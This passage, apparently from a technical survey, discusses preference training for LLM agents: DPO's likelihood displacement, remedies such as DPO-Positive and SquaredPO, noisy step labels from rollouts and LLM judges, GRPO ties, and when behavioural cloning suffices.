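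When an argument was missing instead of a tool, the test favoured the earlier turn. Training on that turn raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, while training on the other turn raised it to 44.5%. Each result for a turn the test did not favour comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall on one turn and a doubling on the other.

### When to stop sampling

At a useful step, developers must still decide how many alternative actions to try. *RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule called reward rising optimization. The agent samples actions one at a time, and rollouts estimate the value of each. Sampling stops when an action's value is at least as high as that of the previous step. The best and worst actions sampled then form a preference pair.

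If the environment is predictable, the previous action's value equals the average value of the next actions, so the rule stops at the first action with an advantage of zero or more. With exact values in the four-action example, it would stop at A or B. In 70% of visits, this happens on the first sample, so there is no second action to compare. The remaining visits pair A or B with C or D. The rule therefore uses fewer samples and avoids penalising B, but the agent never learns from it to prefer A to B.

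| Method (2B model) | WebShop score | Samples per step | InterCode-SQL score | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 61.4 | 4 | 52.4 | 3 |
| Always five samples | 61.2 | 5 | 54.7 | 5 |
| Reward rising | 62.9 | 1.86 | 55.1 | 1.64 |

Wang and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, so the rule may not produce better agents than always taking five samples. But its agents performed as well with about a third of the samples, which saves computation when each sample needs its own rollouts.

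### Which length suits which task

The studies differ on how much shorter comparisons help. On WebShop, IPR's lead over ETO is 3.9 points in the IPR paper, 0.2 points in the HPL paper's tests of a 7B model, and 9.1 points in the tests of reward rising optimization. The environment is the same, so the models, the data and how each team implemented the baselines must matter a great deal.

Comparing whole runs makes sense for short tasks where only the final result is available. Its main fault is that training also pushes down the good actions in a failed run, and this gets worse as runs get longer. If a single mistake ruins a five-step run, 80% of the actions pushed down were fine, and in a 30-step run, 97% were. Expert runs on WebShop average about five turns, which may be why ETO does well there.

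Comparing single steps suits longer tasks in which a few decisions determine the result, provided the labels are good. Search is a good example, since a judge can often tell from the text that a query is useless. Comparing segments makes more sense for conversations and household tasks, where the agent may not yet be able to follow up a good first action.

Cost and access may determine the choice regardless of these considerations. To start new rollouts from the middle of a run, developers must return the environment to an earlier state. They can do this in a simulator, but they can't undo a purchase on a live website. In live environments like this, they have to compare whole runs or rely on a judge who reads the record.

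## When the preferred and rejected actions are nearly alike

Xiong and colleagues' claim that DPO "captures nuanced preferences" matters most when the two actions in a pair are close. Actions can be close in value, like queries A and B in the four-action example, which succeed 80% and 75% of the time. They can also be close in wording but far apart in value. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released about 4.5 million preference pairs of tool calls. In one pair, both calls request the price of Bitcoin and differ only in the capitalization of the currency. The preferred call uses "usd" and the rejected call uses "USD", which would fail with a case-sensitive tool.

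Training with DPO can make the preferred action less likely when the two actions are worded similarly. If they are similar in value, it can turn a slight preference into a nearly absolute one.

### Separate logits

The first problem can't occur if every action has its own logit. A DPO update then raises the logit of the preferred action by some amount δ, lowers that of the rejected action by δ and leaves the others alone. If the probabilities were *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ before the update, the preferred action's new probability is

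$$\frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^- e^{-2\delta} + (1 - p^+ - p^-)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

The denominator shrinks as δ grows, so the preferred action becomes more likely however large the step is. Training on a preference for A over B with δ = 1 raises A's probability from 30% to 65%.

When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair of responses, the preferred response became more likely. But when they took one training step on a batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which meant that the update for one response also changed the likelihood of others.

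### Shared features

In a neural network, all actions depend on the same parameters. Let *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ be the gradients of the two actions' log probabilities with respect to those parameters. A small DPO step changes the log probability of the preferred action in proportion to

$$\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

The first term comes from pushing the preferred action up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected action down. If the actions share internal features, the dot product is positive, so pushing the rejected action down also pushes the preferred action down. If the actions have separate logits, the whole expression equals 1 − *p*⁺ + *p*⁻, which is never negative.

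The dot product can't be larger than the product of the two gradients' lengths, so however similar the actions are, the preferred action's probability can fall only if the rejected action has the longer gradient. Gradients tend to be long for actions that are improbable or contain many tokens, and short for actions that the model already takes almost every time. Fine-tuning an agent on the preferred actions before DPO therefore makes such a fall more likely, because it raises those actions' probabilities and so tends to shorten their gradients.

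*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector *h*. Each token has an output vector *w*, and its logit is the dot product *w* · *h*. When each action is a single token, DPO moves *h* in the direction *w*⁺ − *w*⁻, where *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Any token whose output vector points that way gains probability, even if it is in neither action.

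Suppose the output vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, and stay fixed during training. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves *h* along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to *h* lowers the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
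|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.1% | 77% |

The probability of "No" rises at first, while "Never" still has some probability left to lose. After that, probability shifts from "No" to "Yes". The DPO loss still improves with each row of the table because the probability of "No" relative to "Never" keeps rising. In the last row, with β = 0.1, the pair still has 80% of its initial weight, so training would continue.

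*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the log probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

### Likelihood displacement in single replies

The preferred response can become less likely even as the loss improves, which Razin and colleagues call *likelihood displacement*. Their simplest test used prompts containing a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts, at the point in training where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

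| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | forms of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Across all the runs, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. This isn't always harmful. In the third row, the lost probability went to other tokens for the same word, such as lowercase "yes". In the other rows, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

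A second experiment shows that training on similar replies can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts and sampled two replies to each from the model they were about to train. They preferred refusals to compliant replies and used a reward model to choose between two replies of the same type. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Although the preferred reply was nearly always a refusal, DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Lowering the probability of one refusal seems to have lowered the probability of what refusals have in common.

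To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *h*<sub>k</sub>⁺ and *h*<sub>k</sub>⁻ are the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the *k*-th token of each reply, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h_k^+\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h_k^-\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

The score is the dot product of the two replies' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. This is the earlier expression with its sign reversed and summed hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred reply's probability.

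The prediction held in tests on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred replies lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other was almost no help in predicting these changes. A possible reason is that the formula gives two identical replies a score of exactly zero, but can give a score well above zero when a long rejected reply shares features with a short preferred one.

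For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them by less. The filter has to discard most of the data, however. It still worked when it kept 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more.

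### Tool calls and search agents

These experiments used chat models and single replies. Agent developers often train on pairs that look even more alike. *When2Call* (2025), for example, creates rejected tool calls by removing a required argument from the correct call or changing that argument's value.

*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measurement on such pairs. The researchers had a model insert typical errors into correct tool calls, so the two calls in a pair differed by only a few tokens. During DPO training, the log probabilities of both the wrong and correct calls fell, and the gradient became very small. Cui and colleagues attribute the small gradient to the similarity of the calls. It could also mean that the model had already separated the pairs, since DPO gives a pair less weight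 as its margin grows.

The text after the differing argument is one source of trouble, because its log-probabilities don't cancel in the DPO loss. The model's hidden vectors for that text are nearly the same in both calls, so a small imbalance between the upward push on the correct call and the downward push on the rejected one can lower the correct call's probability.

Cui and colleagues switched to Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which scores each call against a reference point instead of against the other call. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 for tool names and arguments across five benchmarks rose from 64.7 to 73.4. This compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding displacement. Their argument that KTO raises the correct token's probability also assumes that the correct call has more weight in the update than the wrong one.

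Pötzsch and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on samples from their own pairs, giving DPO and an SFT term equal weight. On a tool-use benchmark, accuracy in the "live" category rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, but the overall score fell from 37.8% to 37.0%. Accuracy at recognising when no tool was suitable fell from 76.0% to 67.5%; the training data had no examples of that situation. Accuracy alone can't show whether the correct calls became more likely.

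*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a problem in GRPO similar to displacement in DPO, where correct answers gain very little probability or even lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that in search agents the decline grew until training collapsed. Its theorem shows that a correct action can lose probability when the incorrect actions are improbable and the model represents them much like the correct one. These conditions match the ones for DPO, which are large gradients and shared features. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't avoid the problem as long as it lowers the probability of actions that resemble good ones.

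### Keeping the preferred action probable

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*⁺ | *s*), to the DPO loss, as Agentic-DPO does. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a more targeted version in 2024, called DPO-Positive. It adds a penalty only if the preferred action has become less likely than under the reference policy:

$$-\log \sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}\right)\right)$$

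Once the preferred action's probability falls below its starting value, the penalty multiplies the upward push on it by 1 + λ. The probability then rises again if (1 + λ)‖*g*⁺‖² is larger than *g*⁺ · *g*⁻.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the downward push instead. They multiply the rejected action's term by a factor *f* between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - f\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

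An *f* of 0.5 gives the same balance between the two pushes as a λ of 1 in DPO-Positive. Mouiche and Bahi's method also weakens the downward push, but only on tokens that are already improbable.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the two gradients point in similar directions in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chat preferences. The dot product was positive in 71% of test pairs, so lowering the probability of the rejected reply would also lower the probability of the preferred one. In one pair the replies were identical, both consisting of the single word "Female."

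DPO-Shift kept the preferred replies probable. With *f* = 0.95, the trained model gave their tokens a typical probability of about 22%, compared with 5% after ordinary DPO. But the model also separated preferred from rejected replies less well, as the paper's theorem predicts, and it is unclear whether performance improved. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, only 10 of the 32 combinations of model and setting beat DPO. An *f* of 0.5 made both models clearly worse, and an *f* of 0.95 improved neither. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons, but the judge in those comparisons also rewarded similarity to a reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers probable.

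Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective, one that penalises changes only to the responses in the data. If some other response has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that objective cuts each response in the data to 37% of its reference probability or less. They derive a condition that a penalty must meet to avoid this, and propose a loss called SquaredPO that meets it. With ρ as the ratio of an action's current probability to its reference probability, the margin becomes

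$$m = \beta\,\frac{\log \rho^+}{\rho^+} - \beta\,\frac{\log \rho^-}{\rho^-}$$

Dividing by ρ makes the margin more sensitive to a drop in either action's probability. At β = 0.1, making the rejected action ten times less likely adds 2.3 to the margin, compared with 0.23 under DPO, so the pair's effect on training fades much sooner. A drop in the preferred action's probability reduces the margin by correspondingly more.

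The researchers trained a chat model to summarise posts and compared its summaries with those of the starting model. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass over the data, but only 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51%, so it avoided this decline but hardly improved on the starting model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. SquaredPO reduced these losses but did not eliminate them.

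### Putting the size of the gap into the loss

These remedies keep the preferred action probable, but they still don't account for how much better it is than the rejected one. When the rewards are the true action values and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by 1.6, and its ratio of A's probability to D's by 148.

Several losses use the reward gap Δ, which is 0.05 for A over B and 0.50 for A over D. The table shows the factor by which each loss would change the ratio of the two actions' probabilities if the judge always preferred A and training ran to the end.

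| Method | Loss for one pair | A over B | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(*m*) | no limit | no limit |
| Required margin | −log σ(*m* − αΔ) | no limit | no limit |
| Weight set by the gap | −Δ log σ(*m*) | no limit | no limit |
| Bounded target (IPO) | (*m*/β − 1/(2β))² | 148 | 148 |
| Target set by the gap | (*m* − Δ)² | 1.6 | 148 |

In 2024, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced DPO with an offset, which adds a required margin so that training continues longer on pairs with a large gap Δ. At the start, the push on a pair is proportional to σ(αΔ), which lies between 0.5 and 1, so no choice of α can make the first push on A over D more than twice as strong as the first push on A over B.

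Weighting the pairs has a larger effect. *MARD* (2026), which trains a model to predict drug interactions, multiplies each pair's loss by the difference between the two actions' scores from a process reward model, with the difference limited to between 0 and 1. If the scores were accurate, the pair A and D would get ten times the weight of the pair A and B. But a weight only changes how fast training separates a pair. If the judge never contradicts itself, enough training would still drive the probability of B towards zero.

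Identity preference optimization (IPO), developed by Azar and colleagues, does give training a finite target, but the target is the same for every pair, as if every reward gap were 0.5. That happens to be right for A and D. For A and B, it would leave B less than 1% as likely as A, although B is nearly as good. Labeling the pair repeatedly can correct this if the judge sometimes prefers B, because the opposite targets average out.

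Setting the target equal to the gap gives the right answer for both pairs if the rewards are accurate. But an error of 0.05 in a score would be as large as the difference between A and B.

All five losses depend only on the difference between the two log ratios, so none of them prevents the probabilities of both actions from falling together. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well as DPO. To fix both problems, a developer needs a loss that accounts for the gap between the actions and a separate term that pushes up the preferred action's probability.

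Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry from 1967, gives a tie the probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(m - \log \nu)\,\sigma(-m - \log \nu)$$

where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν makes ties more common. With ν = 3, two actions with equal rewards tie half the time. The probability of a tie is highest when *m* is zero, so training on a tie holds the two actions at their original ratio. If the judge called A and B a tie, the agent would go on choosing B more often than A. That loses the slight preference for A, but each choice of B costs only 0.05.

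### Whether to drop close pairs

Dropping close pairs, as Razin and colleagues' results suggest developers should, brought little benefit in a later test. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed pairs whose two replies had similar probabilities under the reference policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on the remaining pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6% when trained on all the pairs. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 23.9% and 24.1%. The result may differ from that of the refusal experiment because this test measured closeness by probability, and two replies can be equally probable but have opposite meanings.

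The paper's method, ComPO, uses the close pairs more cautiously. It tries well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which make the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and uses the results to choose the direction in which to adjust the layer. Adding this step raised the two win rates to 35.8% and 26.2%. On another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Mistral model did worse with ComPO than with ordinary DPO, at 10.5% against 14.4%.

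How much an agent loses when a pair is dropped depends on how the two actions are alike. Dropping the preference for A over B loses at most 0.05 in that state, but dropping the preference for "usd" over "USD" removes the only evidence about a detail that decides whether the call works. A filter based on wording or hidden vectors can't distinguish these cases because it uses no information about what happens after the action. The pairs that teach an agent its finest distinctions are therefore also the least safe to use with DPO.

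If developers keep such pairs, they should track the probability of the preferred action during training. The usual measure, the share of pairs with a positive margin, can improve while both actions become less likely, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes.

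## When the step labels cannot separate two actions

A loss can account for how much better one action is than another only if the labels measure that difference, and no training method can recover a distinction that the labels lack. When two actions are almost equally good, labels are often too noisy or too coarse to separate them. Some labels are also systematically wrong, so collecting more data would repeat the error.

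### Sampling error in rollouts

The table shows how often averages over a few rollouts rank two actions from the four-action example correctly. The true values are 0.80 for the precise query A, 0.75 for the vaguer query B and 0.30 for the guess D.

| Actions | Rollouts of each | Right order | Tie | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| A and B | 20 | 58% | 14% | 28% |
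| A and D | 5 | 92% | 6% | 2% |

Going from five rollouts to 20 halves the ties between A and B but leaves the reversals at 28%, because some of the former ties now come out in the wrong order. After *n* rollouts of each action, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

As with pairs of whole runs, it takes about 550 rollouts of each action to bring this down to half the true difference.

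Picking the extremes of several noisy estimates makes a false preference more likely. In their tests of reward rising optimization, Wang and colleagues pair the action with the highest average against the one with the lowest, and require no minimum gap. Suppose an agent samples five actions that all succeed 80% of the time, and each gets five rollouts. The highest and lowest estimates differ in 98% of cases, by 0.39 on average, so training would nearly always use a preference pair that reflects only noise. The stopping rule reduces this problem, since it usually compares fewer actions.

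Turning the estimates into yes-or-no labels loses still more information. *SCAN* (2025), on process reward models for mathematics, labels a step correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer. With five rollouts, this rule would label A correct almost every time, but it would also label D correct 83% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that "correct" labels based on very few successes act like reversed labels, because the model often succeeded only by correcting itself later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) cleans up such labels by combining them with the reward model's own confidence, and reports gains of up to 27 points of F1 in telling correct steps from incorrect ones. These results concern reasoning problems, though, where a step is either right or wrong.

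### What thresholds throw away

A common precaution is to drop pairs whose estimates are too close, as Xiong and colleagues do in IPR. On ALFWorld, where a run either succeeds or fails, their threshold of 0.5 means that they keep a pair only if one action has at least three more successes than the other in five rollouts.

In the four-action example, that threshold would keep 53% of the comparisons between A and D, and almost none of those would be reversed. It would keep only 6% of the comparisons between A and B, and 29% of those would be reversed, compared with 40% of the untied comparisons without the threshold. So the threshold discards nearly all the evidence about the close pair, and what it keeps is only somewhat more reliable.

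Choosing B in one state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, which may not matter much, but the loss can add up over a long task. If a task contained ten such choices, and each B multiplied the chance of success by 0.75/0.80, an agent that always took B would succeed about half as often as one that always took A.

IPR has a further bias, because it keeps a pair only when the expert's action scores higher than the agent's. If the expert took B and the agent proposed A, IPR could only record a pair that wrongly prefers B to A.

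### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

More data reduces sampling error but not other kinds of error. In *RAG-Gym*, Xiong and colleagues trained reward models for their search agent on labels from different sources and used each model to choose the agent's actions. The 2WikiMultihopQA scores come from the later version of the paper, and the MedQA figures come from the earlier one.

| Source of the labels | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | MedQA, accuracy | Agreement with experts on MedQA |
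|---|---|---|---|
| Final results only | 55.6 | 66.8 | – |
| Rollouts | 49.6 | 68.3 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o rankings | 57.9 | 72.0 | 85.9% |
| None (random choice) | – | 68.3 | 50.0% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, rollout labels did worst, 8.3 points behind GPT-4o's rankings, because of false positives. When the agent can answer from memory, rollouts give high labels to useless searches, an error that GPT-4o was instructed to avoid.

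False positives don't explain why training on final results alone did better than rollouts, since final results also reward lucky answers. Perhaps the outcome model did better because it scores whole runs and doesn't have to assign credit to individual searches. Rollouts did better on MedQA, but the gap is about 20 questions out of 1,273 and could be chance. GPT-4o's rankings came first on both benchmarks.

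A run's final result is often misleading about its individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or harmful. In successful runs on HotpotQA, 14.0% of the steps were harmful. In failed runs on a function-calling benchmark, 64.3% of the steps were helpful, even though the experts had to label as harmful every step that depended on an earlier, uncorrected mistake.

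Labels taken from the agent's own internal signals can have the opposite fault. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its current step is correct. These worked well when the earlier steps were correct. In a test where earlier steps contained errors and the agent either continued the error or repaired it, the classifiers did no better than chance, and some did worse, because they had learned to detect whether a step fits the history. Used as step rewards, they would teach an agent to continue its errors. Classifiers based on the model's attention patterns (which earlier text it draws on) ranked repairs above continued errors more often than not.

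### Judges and close calls

Xiong and colleagues measured the 85.9% agreement on MedQA by comparing four experts' choices of actions for 200 questions with those of a reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings for 800 other questions. The figure therefore reflects the reward model's errors as well as GPT-4o's, and some of the disagreement may be among the experts themselves.

A single average also doesn't show which comparisons the reward model and the experts disagree on. Suppose three quarters of the comparisons were clear, and the reward model agreed with the experts on 98% of those. It could then reach 85.9% overall by agreeing on only about half of the rest, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the disagreements were instead spread evenly, the same 85.9% would mean that the labels were quite good even for close calls.

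Tests on chat answers suggest that the errors are concentrated in close comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed LLM judges the same two answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*). The answers in clear pairs came from six models of very different ability, while those in close pairs all came from one model.

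| Judge | Verdict changed, clear pairs | Verdict changed, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures include differences between people, because a different person judged each order. The close pairs resemble the candidates in *RAG-Gym*, where a single agent writes all the candidates for a given state. But a search query is much shorter than a chat answer, and GPT-4o judged the candidates by fixed criteria. When Feng and colleagues had each judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, inconsistent verdicts fell by 16%.

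Newer judges are more consistent, but still far from perfect. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89% of comparisons when the order of the two ideas changed. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, but in only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity. People and models seldom chose opposite winners; more often, one chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

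If developers forbid ties, a judge has to pick a winner even when two actions seem equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each. Scored separately, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. Voting makes verdicts more stable, but it does not correct a judge's consistent bias.

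The repeatability of a model judge's scores for agent steps depends on what the judge assesses. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that model judges gave very similar scores on repeated runs when rating the choice of tools, and less similar scores when rating the quality of a plan. Accuracy is lower than repeatability might suggest. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error in 65.8% of agent runs. Models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as helpful.

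The human labels in that benchmark are good but not exact. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps when they could consult labels from three models. A separate group that worked without the model labels matched the final labels on 84.1%. Even perfect labels on a three-point scale would probably be "helpful" for both A and B, so they could not separate the two actions.

### What a wrong label does in training

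The table shows the agent's expected result after one training step of the size used in the earlier examples, starting from 0.65.

| Label | SFT on the selected action | DPO on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: A selected, or A over B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Slightly wrong: B selected, or B over A | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Badly wrong: D selected, or D over A | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Reversing the close pair loses only 0.01 here. SFT trains the agent to copy B, the slightly worse action, which lowers the probability of A from 30% to 18%. DPO lowers it to 7% because it also trains directly against A. The agent still does better than before, because B is better than most of what it used to do. Ranking the guess above A does much more damage. Systematic errors that reverse a large gap, such as crediting useless searches, are therefore more harmful than random errors on close pairs.

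Random errors also partly cancel if similar states come up often. Suppose developers label A and B using five-rollout comparisons and drop the ties, and A wins 60% of the time. SFT would teach the agent to choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. DPO would fit a margin of log(0.6/0.4), which at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 60. With 20 rollouts per action, the factor is about 1,200. The best policy under DPO's own objective, with action values as rewards, multiplies the ratio by only 1.6. More careful labelling makes this exaggeration worse because DPO fits a larger reward gap when the labels are more consistent.

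Several variants of DPO try to correct for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for the case where a known share ε of the labels is reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(a^+, a^-) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(a^-, a^+)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

On average, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It puts typical values of ε between 0.05 and 0.2. But one value of ε can't fit all pairs when five rollouts reverse 40% of the untied verdicts on A and B and only 2% of those on A and D. If the correct label for a close pair is always "A over B", the correction also removes the label noise, which was all that kept the margin finite, and training would drive the probability of B towards zero.

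*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead reduces the weight of pairs that look suspect. Its experiments randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of chat preferences. The resulting models won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. Reversed pairs lost about two to three times as much weight as the others, so the method finds some of them. But the win rate was highest when 30% of the labels were reversed, which suggests that part of the benefit came from restraining DPO in general. Random reversals also differ from a real judge's errors, which are probably more common on close pairs.

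A process reward model averages over many labels before anyone uses it to choose an action. Fitted to the same five-rollout verdicts, it would score A above B by about 0.4, and at run time only the order matters. It would need roughly 130 comparisons in states that it treats alike, or 650 rollouts of each action, before A's lead was twice its standard error. That is more than the 550 needed for the raw averages, because a verdict omits the size of the difference. DPO also averages over labels, but it builds the result into the agent, whereas developers can replace a faulty reward model without changing the agent. Averaging does not remove systematic error in either method. On MedQA, the reward model trained on rollout labels chose actions no better than chance.

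### Tied labels

If a judge can't separate A and B, and developers break the tie at random, SFT moves the agent towards choosing the two equally often, while DPO leaves their ratio unchanged on average. Breaking ties by position is riskier, because a judge that favours the first option would always prefer the expert's action if the prompt always listed that action first. Developers should therefore shuffle the order. They could also ask in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts but, like a threshold, this mostly removes close pairs.

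GRPO learns nothing from a group whose samples all have the same score, whether the samples are whole runs or single tool calls, as they are in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026). *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that loss and accuracy curves can look normal while this happens.

Ties happen often. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts at mathematics problems during training with a variant of GRPO, and in 69% of the groups all four attempts got the same reward. Only 12.5% would have tied if the model had solved every problem half the time, but a model solves many problems nearly always or nearly never. Scoring each attempt against a fixed reference instead of the group's average raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four. With groups of eight, where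 ties are rarer, it raised accuracy only from 81.7% to 85.8%. A fixed reference lets training use tied groups, but it still raises or lowers the probability of all the tied actions together, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer A over B if the checker accepts both.

A group that is almost tied has the opposite problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a success gets an advantage of

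$$\sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}$$

where *n*⁺ and *n*⁻ are the numbers of successes and failures in the group. The only success among eight attempts gets 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38. If the lone success is a labelling error, such as a lucky guess that the checker accepted, it pushes the agent seven times as hard as it would in a group where only one attempt failed.

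## How far supervised training can go without a comparison

Supervised training on the selected action avoids some of the worst problems of preference pairs and step rewards. It has no rejected action that can lower the probability of the preferred one, and it gives the agent no score to exploit. With enough good demonstrations, the agent might not need to see alternative actions at all.

### Critical states

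*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed set of recorded runs but uses the rewards in them. If the expert is perfect and the agent starts from the same situations as the expert, no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. The remaining errors come from states missing from the data, where recorded rewards don't help either.

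But real experts make mistakes, and a clone copies them. Suppose an expert in the four-action example chooses the precise query A 50% of the time, the vaguer query B 45% and the guess D 5%. SFT reproduces all three rates, so the clone has a 23% chance of guessing at least once in five such choices. A learner that also uses the final results can drop D, and it doesn't have to reproduce the expert's arbitrary split between A and B.

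How much this helps depends on the number of critical states, where only a few actions are good. In a non-critical state, a large set of actions satisfies

$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \leq \frac{\epsilon}{H}$$

Here *Q*\* is the value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, *H* is the number of steps, and ε is the total loss that developers will accept over the task. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal without hitting a wall. In open space it can go in many directions, but in a narrow tunnel only a few work.

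In a critical state, offline reinforcement learning and cloning have to learn the same precise action, so they do equally well. In other states, offline reinforcement learning can settle on any good action, while cloning still copies the expert's whole mix of actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning can match or beat cloning when about one step per run is critical, but their proof requires data on every action in every state.

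A search agent's first query is usually non-critical, because many wordings find the right article, but the order number in a refund request is critical. The definition is strict for long tasks, though. B is worse than A by 0.05, so in a ten-step task B counts as good only if developers will accept a total loss of 0.5.

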